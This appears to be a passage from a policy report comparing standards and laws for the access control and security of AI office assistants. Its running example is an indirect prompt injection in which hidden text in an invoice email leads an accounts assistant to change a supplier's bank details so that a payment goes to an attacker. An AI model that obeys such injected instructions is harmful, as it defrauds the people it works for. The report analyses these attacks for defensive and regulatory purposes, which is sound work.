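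Its sample text on least privilege has the same weakness as the accounts office's own paperwork. Under this text, an organisation should grant users, services, models and pipelines only the minimum access they need "to perform the assigned functions" of the system. Updating the supplier register is one of the accounts assistant's assigned functions, so the permission that let the attacker in would pass a review based on this wording.

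Other candidate controls are more promising. One restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, another covers fail-safe procedures, and a third is meant to stop data from leaving the system. NIST picked them for programs such as those that predict when a machine will break down. Such a program can ignore readings from an unknown sensor, but an accounts assistant has to read email from outside the company. For agents, NIST would have to restrict what the assistant may do with a value from an email, as clause 6 does. This modest change to an existing control would cover a good part of what is missing from current practice.

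The overlays also assume that an organisation already has SP 800-53's controls for moderate-impact systems. That is a reasonable assumption for a federal agency, but a small accounts office is unlikely to have those controls. NIST has asked reviewers to suggest other starting points.

### The Five Eyes guidance

Governments have been quicker to publish general advice. On 1 May 2026, Australia's national cyber security centre and five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) mainly concerns agents built on language models, and covers both the agents' own behaviour and attacks on them.

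The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that an agent inherits from its language model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who hides instructions in a phishing email so that an agent monitoring the mailbox downloads malware. The attack on the accounts office is the same, with a change of bank details in place of the malware.

The most restrictive advice is to deploy agents step by step and keep them to low-risk tasks, and ASD's ACSC (2026) repeats it in its notice of the publication. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what companies buy assistants to do. "Low-risk" is also open to interpretation. The accounts office might decide that preparing payments is low-risk because a clerk releases each one, but the clerk released the payment to the attacker.

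Kovalsky (2026), in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, highlights a more concrete instruction to list exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to review the list whenever that changes. Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, calls this "a named federal security requirement", which overstates its status because joint guidance isn't binding by itself. Compliance is easy to check, though, since an assessor can ask for the list and compare it with the settings. The accounts office had an accurate list and it didn't help, but many companies would probably be surprised by what theirs contained.

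### The October incident practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A task group from NIST's industry consortium commented on the practices before publication, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

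The agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out prompt injection, but the theft through the cleaning invoice would still count as a cybersecurity incident under an older definition that they quote in a footnote. That definition covers anything that jeopardises the integrity of information without lawful authority. The October practices cover only one of these two kinds of incident, and a company needs a plan for both.

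Parnes has a fair complaint about the document's audience. It is mainly for organisations that are training or evaluating agents, but agents under test have got into the systems of outside organisations that were doing neither at the time.

National Law Review calls the practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agentic AI. The Five Eyes guidance came out more than five months earlier and is more relevant to a company that has bought an assistant.

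### OWASP and the industry groups

Outside government, OWASP has probably done the most to give developers a shared vocabulary. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks prompt injection first. The 2025 edition also lists "excessive agency", or giving an application more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which lists attacks that redirect an agent's goals first, followed by misuse of tools and abuse of identity and privileges.

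These lists are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but they aren't meant for checking a product. If a vendor claims to "address the OWASP Top 10", its customers still know very little about whether an email can make the assistant change bank account details.

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is closer to what an assessor needs. It is modeled on OWASP's long-established standard for web applications, which lists specific properties for a tester to verify. Volunteers were still drafting the AI version in 2025. OWASP doesn't certify products, so even after the standard is finished, someone else would have to run the tests and vouch for the results.

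The Coalition for Secure AI, whose members include several of the largest AI developers, publishes guidance that includes a proposal to recheck an agent before critical operations. Members of such a group know the technology well, but they also sell it, and they have little reason to volunteer for a test their own products might fail.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit whose members include cloud providers and their customers, has gone further towards a scheme buyers can use. In July 2025 it published the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of control objectives. Vendors can list their answers to a questionnaire based on the matrix in a public registry, and a higher level adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Customers can use this information to compare vendors, but the control objectives typically require a vendor to define and operate a suitable process and let the vendor decide what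 is suitable.

### ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27090 and ETSI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI standard that a company can most readily get certified against. It does for AI roughly what ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security.

Microsoft obtained a certificate in 2025 that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot. The three flaws that Cato Networks disclosed in December 2026 were in the same product. The certificate may still have been accurate, because the auditors checked how Microsoft manages AI, not whether a hidden paragraph in an email could make Copilot send out documents. A good management system might have helped Microsoft fix the flaws sooner. But a customer would have been wrong to take the certificate as evidence that Copilot could resist prompt injection.

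ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to the subject because it covers attacks on AI systems. ISO put a draft to the vote in 2025. However, the document is guidance to help organisations understand threats and choose responses, and they couldn't be certified against it even in its final form.

ETSI's baseline is the clearest example of an AI security standard in the strict sense. It began as a British government code of practice, became the technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025, and is now a European Standard, EN 304 223. It contains numbered requirements for developers and operators, many of which use the word "shall". ETSI doesn't certify products, but a vendor can claim conformity and a customer can require it by contract.

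Under one of the requirements, AI systems that interact with other systems should have only the permissions they need to function, and someone should assess the risk. This is a sensible baseline and better than giving an assistant an administrator's account. But it has the same problem as NIST's sample text, because the accounts office could write a risk assessment, keep the permission to edit suppliers and still conform.

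| Issuer and document | Date | Status | Testable access requirements? | Can anyone be certified against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Programme of work | No | No |
| NIST, identity and authorisation project | Concept paper February 2026, tenets October 2026 | Guidance; practice guide still to come | No, principles so far | No |
| NIST, SP 800-53 overlay for agents | Series due in 2027 | Planned | Possibly, once written | Not by itself |
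| Six Five Eyes agencies, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | May 2026 | Guidance | Mostly general advice | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, incident practices | October 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Not its purpose | No |
| OWASP, Top 10 lists for LLM and agentic applications | November 2024 and December 2025 | Lists of risks | No | No |
| OWASP, AI Security Verification Standard | In draft in 2025 | Draft standard | Yes | Not by OWASP |
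| Coalition for Secure AI, paper on agent identity | 2026 | Guidance | Proposals only | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance, AI Controls Matrix | July 2025 | Control catalogue | Partly; vendors set the details | Public self-assessment; higher level uses ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Standard | No | Yes, for an organisation's management of AI |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft vote in 2025 | Guidance | No | No |
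| ETSI TS 104 223, now EN 304 223 | April 2025 | Standard | Some, in general terms | Not by ETSI |

### Agreement on principles, few pass marks

The documents that discuss access agree surprisingly closely, given how many organisations wrote them. They recommend that an agent have its own identity and no more access than it needs, that its operator monitor what it does, and that a person be involved when the stakes are high. None proposes leaving all of this to the model's training. The CISA summary of the Five Eyes guidance, for example, calls for layered defences as well as limits on access. A standards committee could probably agree on these points quickly.

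They also mostly agree that existing security frameworks are the place to start. This is practical because companies already have staff who know those frameworks and auditors who can check compliance. The drawback is that the frameworks tie access to a role or a system, but the accounts assistant's access was dangerous only while it was reading a stranger's email. One commenter under NIST's August post describes this problem as a gap between being authorised at the start and still being authorised as the work changes.

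None of the documents sets a pass mark for resisting manipulation. They don't specify how many attempts a tester should make, how much the tester should know about the defences, or how many forged changes may get through. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 without such a test, while OWASP's verification standard includes tests but doesn't lead to a certificate. Someone could combine testing and certification fairly quickly by having an accredited laboratory test products against OWASP's items, but the laboratory would still need a method for adaptive attacks and a rule about which results count as failure.

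Nobody has settled how to handle changes to an assistant after it has been certified. Management standards address such changes by requiring regular reviews, which are adequate for a policy document but slow for a product whose model changes every few months.

Several of these gaps are reasonable for documents this new. NIST would have been unwise to set a limit on attack success rates in early 2026, when the best models' rates were falling quickly and stronger automated attacks were still to come. But NIST or ETSI could already write rules for ordinary software outside the model, such as a rule that no email may change a stored account number, because these don't depend on which model is used.

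### Who follows any of this?

There is little independent evidence of adoption. The 600 responses to NIST show that many organisations care about the subject, or at least want to influence the result, but not how many companies give their agents separate identities.

NIST's findings from those responses and from talking to companies are discouraging. Its staff wrote in August that giving agents personal and company passwords has "quickly become a common pattern". They also said many technology vendors are building registries, credentials and policy management for agents. But a company may buy a good identity system and still leave the assistant it installed last year logged in as an employee.

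Kovalsky goes further and claims that few federal agencies could produce a list of what their agents can reach on request. He cites a May 2026 survey with 275 respondents. This is vendor evidence, as his employer sells security products to government. The survey was also conducted in the month the guidance came out, so it couldn't show whether the guidance had changed anything. His claim is plausible, but it needs checking by someone without a commercial interest, such as an agency's own inspectors.

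Kovalsky has a better argument in the theft of OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI sales chat agent made by Salesloft. In August 2025 attackers used the tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations that had connected Drift to their customer records, without having to manipulate the agent. Kovalsky says the tokens carried broad access that customers rarely reviewed. The theft predates the Five Eyes guidance, so it isn't evidence against the guidance, but it shows how many organisations had made the same mistake at once.

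Large AI vendors have paid for ISO/IEC 42001 audits, presumably because corporate customers ask for them. This suggests that a voluntary standard with a certificate could spread without a law, at least among companies that sell to large businesses. NIST's documents often spread in a similar way. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm that advises financial companies, tells clients that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but frequently influence what supervisors expect and what buyers demand, and that companies that take part early may be able to shape them.

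The same route could also spread a weak standard. If buyers accept a certificate for managing AI, a vendor has less reason to pay for a test in which testers email its assistant a forged notice of new bank details 200 times.

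## What do regulators already require, and by when?

A law could make vendors pay for the test that buyers don't demand. Whether today's laws do so depends on whether they have binding rules that cover an ordinary office assistant and specifically address access or manipulation, and on when those rules start to apply. The European Union has the most detailed AI law, but its cybersecurity rules don't apply until December 2027, and even then they probably won't cover the accounts assistant.

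### Why most office assistants aren't high-risk

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems and places few requirements on most others. Its cybersecurity requirement, Article 15, applies only to high-risk systems.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. One is to be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. Amendments from July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude systems that only provide user assistance, convenience or automation unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger someone's health. The other way is to do a job listed in the Act's Annex III. Matching cleaning invoices isn't listed, but recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing, education, policing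 and the running of critical infrastructure are, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The same assistant can become high-risk if the company uses it for something else, such as ranking job applicants. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists this as a typical high-risk use, along with allocating tasks and monitoring staff. It adds that, under the Commission's draft guidance, the system's actual influence on a decision matters most, so a manager's sign-off may not change the classification.

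A company that turns an ordinary assistant into a high-risk one this way takes on the legal duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever puts a system on the market. The original vendor normally has to help with documents and technical access. Under the July amendments, it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Vendors of office assistants have good reason to include that condition in their terms, which could leave the HR department responsible for the cybersecurity of a product it can't inspect.

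The Act does impose a few duties that matter to the accounts office. The vendor has to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. The company has to support its staff's "AI literacy", which could include showing the clerk what white text can do. The amended law doesn't require any particular level of knowledge, though. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques doesn't help here, because it concerns AI systems that manipulate people.

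### Does Article 15 cover prompt injection?

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, a description that broadly fits the sender of the cleaning invoice.

The article then lists attacks that a provider's measures must address "where appropriate": poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The list doesn't name prompt injection. The closest item is inputs designed to cause a mistake, which the article also calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". Researchers developed those terms largely for image recognition, where changing a few pixels can make a program misread a road sign. A hidden paragraph of instructions is rather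 different, but indirect injection is probably covered, because such a paragraph is still an input designed to cause a mistake and the list sets a minimum.

The article doesn't settle whether the warehouse worker who claims to be the finance director is an unauthorised third party. He works for the company and has his own login, so a vendor could argue that he isn't. The company would answer that he had no authority to add a supplier.

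Even where Article 15 applies, it requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. It doesn't mention permissions or limit how often attacks may succeed. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its attack success rate. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. These could eventually include a benchmark for prompt injection.

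### How a standard becomes a route to legal compliance

The vagueness is partly deliberate. EU product laws usually state a goal and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which acquire legal force in stages:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular requirements of a law.
2. A technical committee of experts, many of whom work for companies, writes a draft.
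3. National standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft, in a stage called the enquiry.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the standard is cited, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Providers can prove compliance another way, but that is more work and less certain. For most systems in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

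Industry experts can therefore write text that determines, in practice, what the law requires. Some people are uncomfortable with this, and a case at the European Ombudsman began with someone investigating how transparent the AI committee's work was and how varied its experts were. As in the Coalition for Secure AI, people who know the technology well often work for companies that sell it.

The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, then by August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament. In October 2025 the two bodies decided that AI standards could skip a final vote if the enquiry went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from such an enquiry will be held for the standard's next version. This saves time, but a weakness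 identified during the enquiry could remain in the published standard.

The first AI Act standard to be finished was EN 18286, on quality management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how an organisation manages its AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything". Complying with it has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other AI Act standards were still unfinished that month.

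Lawmakers gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The July amendments don't link either date to the publication of standards, so Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

Many assistants could remain outside the rules for longer. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a developer replaces an assistant's model every few months, whether the rules apply may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

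### The draft on AI cybersecurity

The standard meant to detail Article 15's requirements is *prEN 18282*. According to its CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry, the draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), took comments until 15 July. The catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date.

EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, prEN 18282 would give a presumption of conformity from about mid-April 2027, seven and a half months before the first high-risk deadline. That's enough time if nothing goes wrong, but a bad enquiry result or an objection from the Commission could use up most of that margin.

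The draft is more specific than the law. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately, and its definition of the indirect kind fits the cleaning invoice exactly. It also counts tampering with the data a system retrieves at runtime as a form of data poisoning, which could cover a false note planted in the supplier register. It covers adversarial testing, the attacker's assumed knowledge, the changes that should trigger new tests, and acceptance criteria. Most of the guidance from NIST and others leaves these subjects open.

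The draft runs to more than 50 pages, but its clause on threats to generative models takes up only about one, compared with roughly two for data poisoning.

The draft's scope could be a bigger problem, because it covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. An authorisation gate and the accounts system's check on who may edit a supplier's details are both ordinary software, so a vendor could argue that neither belongs in a prEN 18282 assessment. An assessor could reply that a gate counts as a "control", which the draft defines as a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack. If the vendor's reading were accepted, the standard would mostly test the model, which offers the weakest guarantees of any part of the product.

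The draft also lets a provider substitute other measures when a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies this in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable because techniques are changing so fast. But a provider that assesses its own system would both write and accept the justification.

The draft can also apply to systems that aren't high-risk. The accounts office could therefore ask for conformity in its contract with the vendor, even though the AI Act wouldn't require it.

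### The model inside the assistant

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one the accounts assistant runs on. Since August 2025 their developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

Only developers of models with "systemic risk" have security duties as well. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these developers to run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The duty to protect the model mostly concerns people stealing it or tampering with it, and the sender of the white text does neither. Adversarial testing could include injection, and the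 leading developers do test for it, but Article 55 doesn't limit how often an injection may succeed.

No harmonised standard is being developed for these models, because the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice. The European Parliament notes that following the code doesn't give developers a presumption of conformity.

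### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, is more promising for the accounts office because it covers most software sold in the EU, whether or not the software is high-risk under the AI Act. An assistant supplied as an application counts as a product, along with any cloud processing the application needs to work. A service that people use only through a website is generally not covered, so the office's legal protection might depend on whether the clerk uses the assistant through an application or a website.

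The Act's essential requirements include access control. Products must "ensure protection from unauthorised access by appropriate control mechanisms", such as authentication and access management, and report possible unauthorised access, according to the copy in Prighter's *Annex I*. This may not cover a confused deputy. The vendor of the accounts assistant could say that it complied, since the assistant was authorised to edit the supplier register.

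Other requirements in the same annex, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025), could help more. A product must limit its attack surfaces, reduce the impact of incidents, and record access to data and changes to it. A gate that refuses account numbers found in emails would reduce the impact of an injection. But the annex doesn't require a gate of any kind, and a vendor might claim that a filter was enough.

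If a high-risk system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions there, the July amendments treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This spares vendors from proving the same thing twice. But some could then satisfy Article 15 without using prEN 18282, by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's list of requirements, which doesn't mention prompt injection. The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are late-stage drafts at best. Even the one that only defines terms, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 40000-1-1*, was listed at the enquiry stage, with publication forecast for December 2026.

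The table puts the dates of both laws together.

| Date | What starts to apply | What it means for the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: bans and AI literacy | The company supports staff training |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties on general-purpose models | Duties for the model's developer only |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: transparency; fines for model developers | Users must know that they are dealing with AI |
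| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | If the product is covered, the vendor reports vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk systems in Annex III | Nothing, unless the company uses it for something like hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining requirements | If the product is covered, access control, logging and limits on the impact of incidents |
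| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | Nothing |

### Older rules that already apply

The accounts office already has some protection before 2027, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has required appropriate security for personal data since 2018. An accounts mailbox contains personal data, so the law covers the assistant that reads it. If an injection made the assistant send that data to a stranger, the company would usually have to tell the regulator within 72 hours. But like Article 15, the GDPR leaves others to decide what security is "appropriate", often after a breach.

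Rules for particular industries can be more precise about access. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to restrict access to their data and systems to what is necessary for approved activities. In the United States, the security rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires that only people and software programs that have been granted access can open electronic health records. An AI assistant is a software program, so an American hospital already has to decide which records its assistant may open. But the permission that caused the trouble in the accounts office could comply with both rules, because somebody had granted it for an approved activity.

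Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name on a credit transfer matches the account holder's, and to warn the payer if it doesn't. This rule isn't about AI or access, but it is the one most likely to have saved the cleaning firm's money. The clerk would have seen a warning unless the attacker's account was in the cleaning firm's name or a similar one. Companies can, however, opt out of the check when they send payments in batches, and this office sends a batch every afternoon. The company could reduce its risk today by leaving the check on.

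### The United States

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor might choose to check what a company's assistants can access, but the accord concerns how the signatories govern themselves, so it is of little use to someone buying an AI assistant to handle accounts.

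State laws do bind companies, but the best-known ones address catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing such risks and to report critical safety incidents. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so a stolen cleaning payment of €600 falls far below it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets large developers and severe harms, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both laws are reasonable responses to the risks they address, but they don't regulate the permissions of ordinary assistants.

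Two California bills from 2025 cover those who check AI systems. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Early drafts offered certified developers a defence in some lawsuits, which would have given a certificate some of the legal value that a harmonised standard has in Europe. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. Bills like these could help supply the qualified assessors that a standard for AI access control would need, but someone else would have to write the test.

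State laws also face opposition from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposed federal legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, which stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. But the uncertainty gives vendors a reason to delay building anything that only one state requires.

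For an ordinary assistant, the most relevant federal power is probably the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) long-standing authority to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology is involved. A vendor that advertised its assistant as "certified secure" because it held a certificate for managing AI might be deceiving its customers. Poor security can also be an unfair practice, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 in a case against the hotel company Wyndham.

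The FTC may be unable to enforce a security order that doesn't name specific practices. After a data leak at LabMD, a medical testing company, the FTC ordered it to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In 2018 an appeals court refused to enforce the order because it didn't tell LabMD which practices to stop or adopt. A court could reject an order to "apply least privilege" to an assistant for the same reason. An order to stop the assistant from changing a stored account number in response to an email would be much easier to defend, and a published standard could supply that kind of wording.

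### Britain and China

Britain has no general AI law. Its consumer-device security law covers internet-connected products rather than office assistants, but its version of the GDPR requires companies to protect the personal data that an assistant handles. In October 2025 the data protection regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a breach more than two years earlier that exposed the data of more than six million people. Among other failings, Capita hadn't done enough to stop an intruder from gaining higher privileges and moving through its network. The case didn't involve an AI assistant, but it shows that the regulator can penalise poor access control under a general duty of security.

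The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, would extend security duties to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Those companies might include some that run AI assistants for their customers.

China has regulated generative AI directly since August 2023, but its interim measures apply only to services offered to the public, not to assistants that companies build solely for their own staff. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added provisions on AI, mostly general commitments to support research, monitor risks and strengthen oversight.

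In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document for public generative AI services. Unlike the European and American rules above, it sets numerical pass marks. A service should refuse at least 95% of questions from a forbidden bank and no more than 5% from an acceptable one, so a provider can't pass by refusing everything. The forbidden questions concern content, including political content that the government wants to suppress, and the test doesn't measure whether an outsider can take over an assistant. But the same format would suit an injection test, with one limit on how many forged changes get through and another on how many honest invoices are blocked.

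## Did earlier security standards come before regulation, and did they work?

A standard for AI access control written now would come before any law requiring one. Security standards for payment cards, consumer devices, basic company security and the certificates that identify websites also began before any law required them. They differ mainly in what made firms comply without a legal requirement.

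### Payment cards

Around 2000, thieves were stealing customers' card numbers in bulk from shops' internet-connected computers. Visa started a security programme for merchants in 2001. Other card networks had their own, so a shop that took several kinds of card had to follow several sets of rules. In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB adopted a single set, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its 12 requirements include encrypting card numbers, restricting who can see them and logging access.

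The card networks wrote the standard into their contracts with the banks that process card payments, and the banks wrote it into their contracts with merchants. A network can fine the bank when a merchant fails to comply, and the bank usually passes the fine on. A merchant that still doesn't comply can lose the ability to take cards. Large merchants need a yearly assessment, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire.

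State laws followed piecemeal. From August 2007 Minnesota banned companies from keeping a card's security code after a sale, which PCI DSS already prohibited. Nevada went furthest, requiring companies that accept cards to comply with the whole standard from January 2010. Later that year Washington State made careless companies liable for the cost of replacing stolen cards, but exempted those that had recently passed an assessment.

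Full compliance was rare for years, and it often didn't last. Verizon, which sells assessments, publishes the share of companies it assesses that meet every requirement. That share was 11.1% in 2013, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014). It peaked at 55.4% in 2016, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*, and then fell to 27.9%, according to Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020). These figures understate how secure the companies were, because a company that misses one control counts as a failure. But Security Magazine (2015) reported that most companies tended to upgrade their security only when the yearly check was near. Almost half of those that passed fell out of compliance within a year, according to PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security*.

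Some of the largest card thefts happened at companies that had recently passed a card-security assessment. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, passed in April 2008 and disclosed a breach the following January. Thieves had entered its network by SQL injection and taken more than 100 million card numbers. Target passed in September 2013. Two months later, thieves who had entered its network with a refrigeration contractor's login began copying card numbers from its tills, eventually taking 40 million.

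The standard's defenders reply that these companies were no longer compliant by the time of the theft. PYMNTS reports that Verizon found no breached organisation that was fully compliant when the breach happened, which is some evidence that compliance helps. If half of all companies complied and compliance made no difference, the chance of ten breached companies all being non-compliant would be about one in a thousand. But investigators look much harder after a theft than assessors did before it, and usually find some requirement the company missed. The gap is clearest in logging. A Verizon specialist told eWeek that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card breach had the requirement to track and monitor access in place.

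National fraud figures don't clearly show whether PCI DSS worked, because chip cards were changing card fraud over the same years. The standard probably got many companies to take sensible precautions they would otherwise have put off, but passing an assessment was probably weak evidence that a company was still secure months later.

### Consumer devices

In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. Its operators used the devices to knock major websites offline. In October 2018, the British government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines for manufacturers. ETSI turned the code into a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020.

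Before 2024, nobody had the power to stop British shops from selling cameras with default passwords. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* says the code "failed to deliver impact". That is a little harsh, since surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that the share of manufacturers with a public way to report security flaws rose from about a tenth in 2018 to about a quarter in 2022. But most manufacturers were still ignoring this guideline after four years, even though it was one of the code's top three and costs very little to follow.

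UK ministers signed regulations in September 2023 that took effect on 29 April 2024, according to techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*. Manufacturers may no longer use universal default passwords, and they must say how to report a flaw and how long a product will get security updates. BSI (2024), the British standards body, matches these duties to only four provisions of ETSI's standard. A manufacturer that follows the relevant provisions counts as complying, according to Bird & Bird's *New UK product security rules for connected products go live in April*. The voluntary standard thus became a route to compliance, much as harmonised standards are in the EU. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of global turnover, according to Privacy World's *What is the PSTI?* (2024).

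The government made only the code's top three principles compulsory because the NCSC considered them proportionate and expected them to make the most difference, according to slides published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. One of the three was that manufacturers should keep software updated, but the law requires them only to disclose how long they will provide updates, or that they will provide none. The guidelines on limiting a product's exposure to attack and checking the data it receives, which are the closest to what an AI assistant needs, stayed voluntary.

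There is little evidence of the law's effect. BSI, which sells product testing, wrote in 2024 that only the password rule affects how a product is designed, and that most products BSI saw already complied with that rule. The code may have worked slowly, or manufacturers may have been preparing for the law. They may also have been responding to California, which signed a law against shared default passwords shortly before Britain published its code. California's law took effect in January 2020.

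### Cyber Essentials

NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2025) traces the scheme to industry, which challenged the intelligence agency GCHQ to identify the security controls that really mattered. GCHQ had been investigating attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack. The five are firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. Outside experts proposed many more, but GCHQ kept the list at five, partly because every addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive to follow.

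The scheme launched in June 2014. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. The Plus level adds independent tests of the company's systems. Within months, the government required a certificate for some of its contracts. As of late 2026, more than 12 years after the launch, no law requires other companies to get one. A cyber security bill was still before the House of Commons in May, according to DSIT (2026), the ministry responsible.

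Government contracts were the most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35% of users in Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned. Growth has been steady, from about 500 certificates a month in January 2017 to 46,245 in the year to June 2026, or about 3,850 a month. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) calculates that this amounts to 52% of large employers but only 1.4% of those with fewer than ten staff. The 52% figure is probably too high, since a large organisation can hold several certificates. In the government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 35% of large businesses and 5% of businesses overall said they had a certificate.

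The government's preferred evidence is that certified organisations make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. According to NCSC, the figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate. An earlier figure, based on 2022 claims, was 80%. The increase implies that certified firms' claims fell by more than half relative to everyone else's. The five controls hardly changed in that time, so the jump probably reflects a small number of claims or a different method of counting.

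The larger difficulty is selection, because careful companies are more likely to get certified. Pye Tait Consulting found that users thought they would very probably have adopted the controls without the certificate. It suggested that these organisations may already be more security-minded, and that they may be overconfident. How much selection matters depends on how many claims the certified firms would have made without certification. The table shows the effect under several assumptions, taking the 92% as accurate.

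| Claims certified firms would have made without the scheme, for every 100 by similar numbers of uncertified firms | Claims they made | Reduction due to the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no selection) | 8 | 92% |
| 50 | 8 | 84% |
| 20 | 8 | 60% |
| 8 (selection explains everything) | 8 | 0% |

Selection could explain the whole gap only if certified firms were more than 12 times less likely to claim for reasons unconnected with the scheme, which is hard to believe. A threefold or fourfold difference is easier to imagine and would still leave a large effect. But nobody has measured the figure in the first column, and claims aren't the same as incidents. The free policy covers only £25,000, so some certified firms may claim on a larger policy instead.

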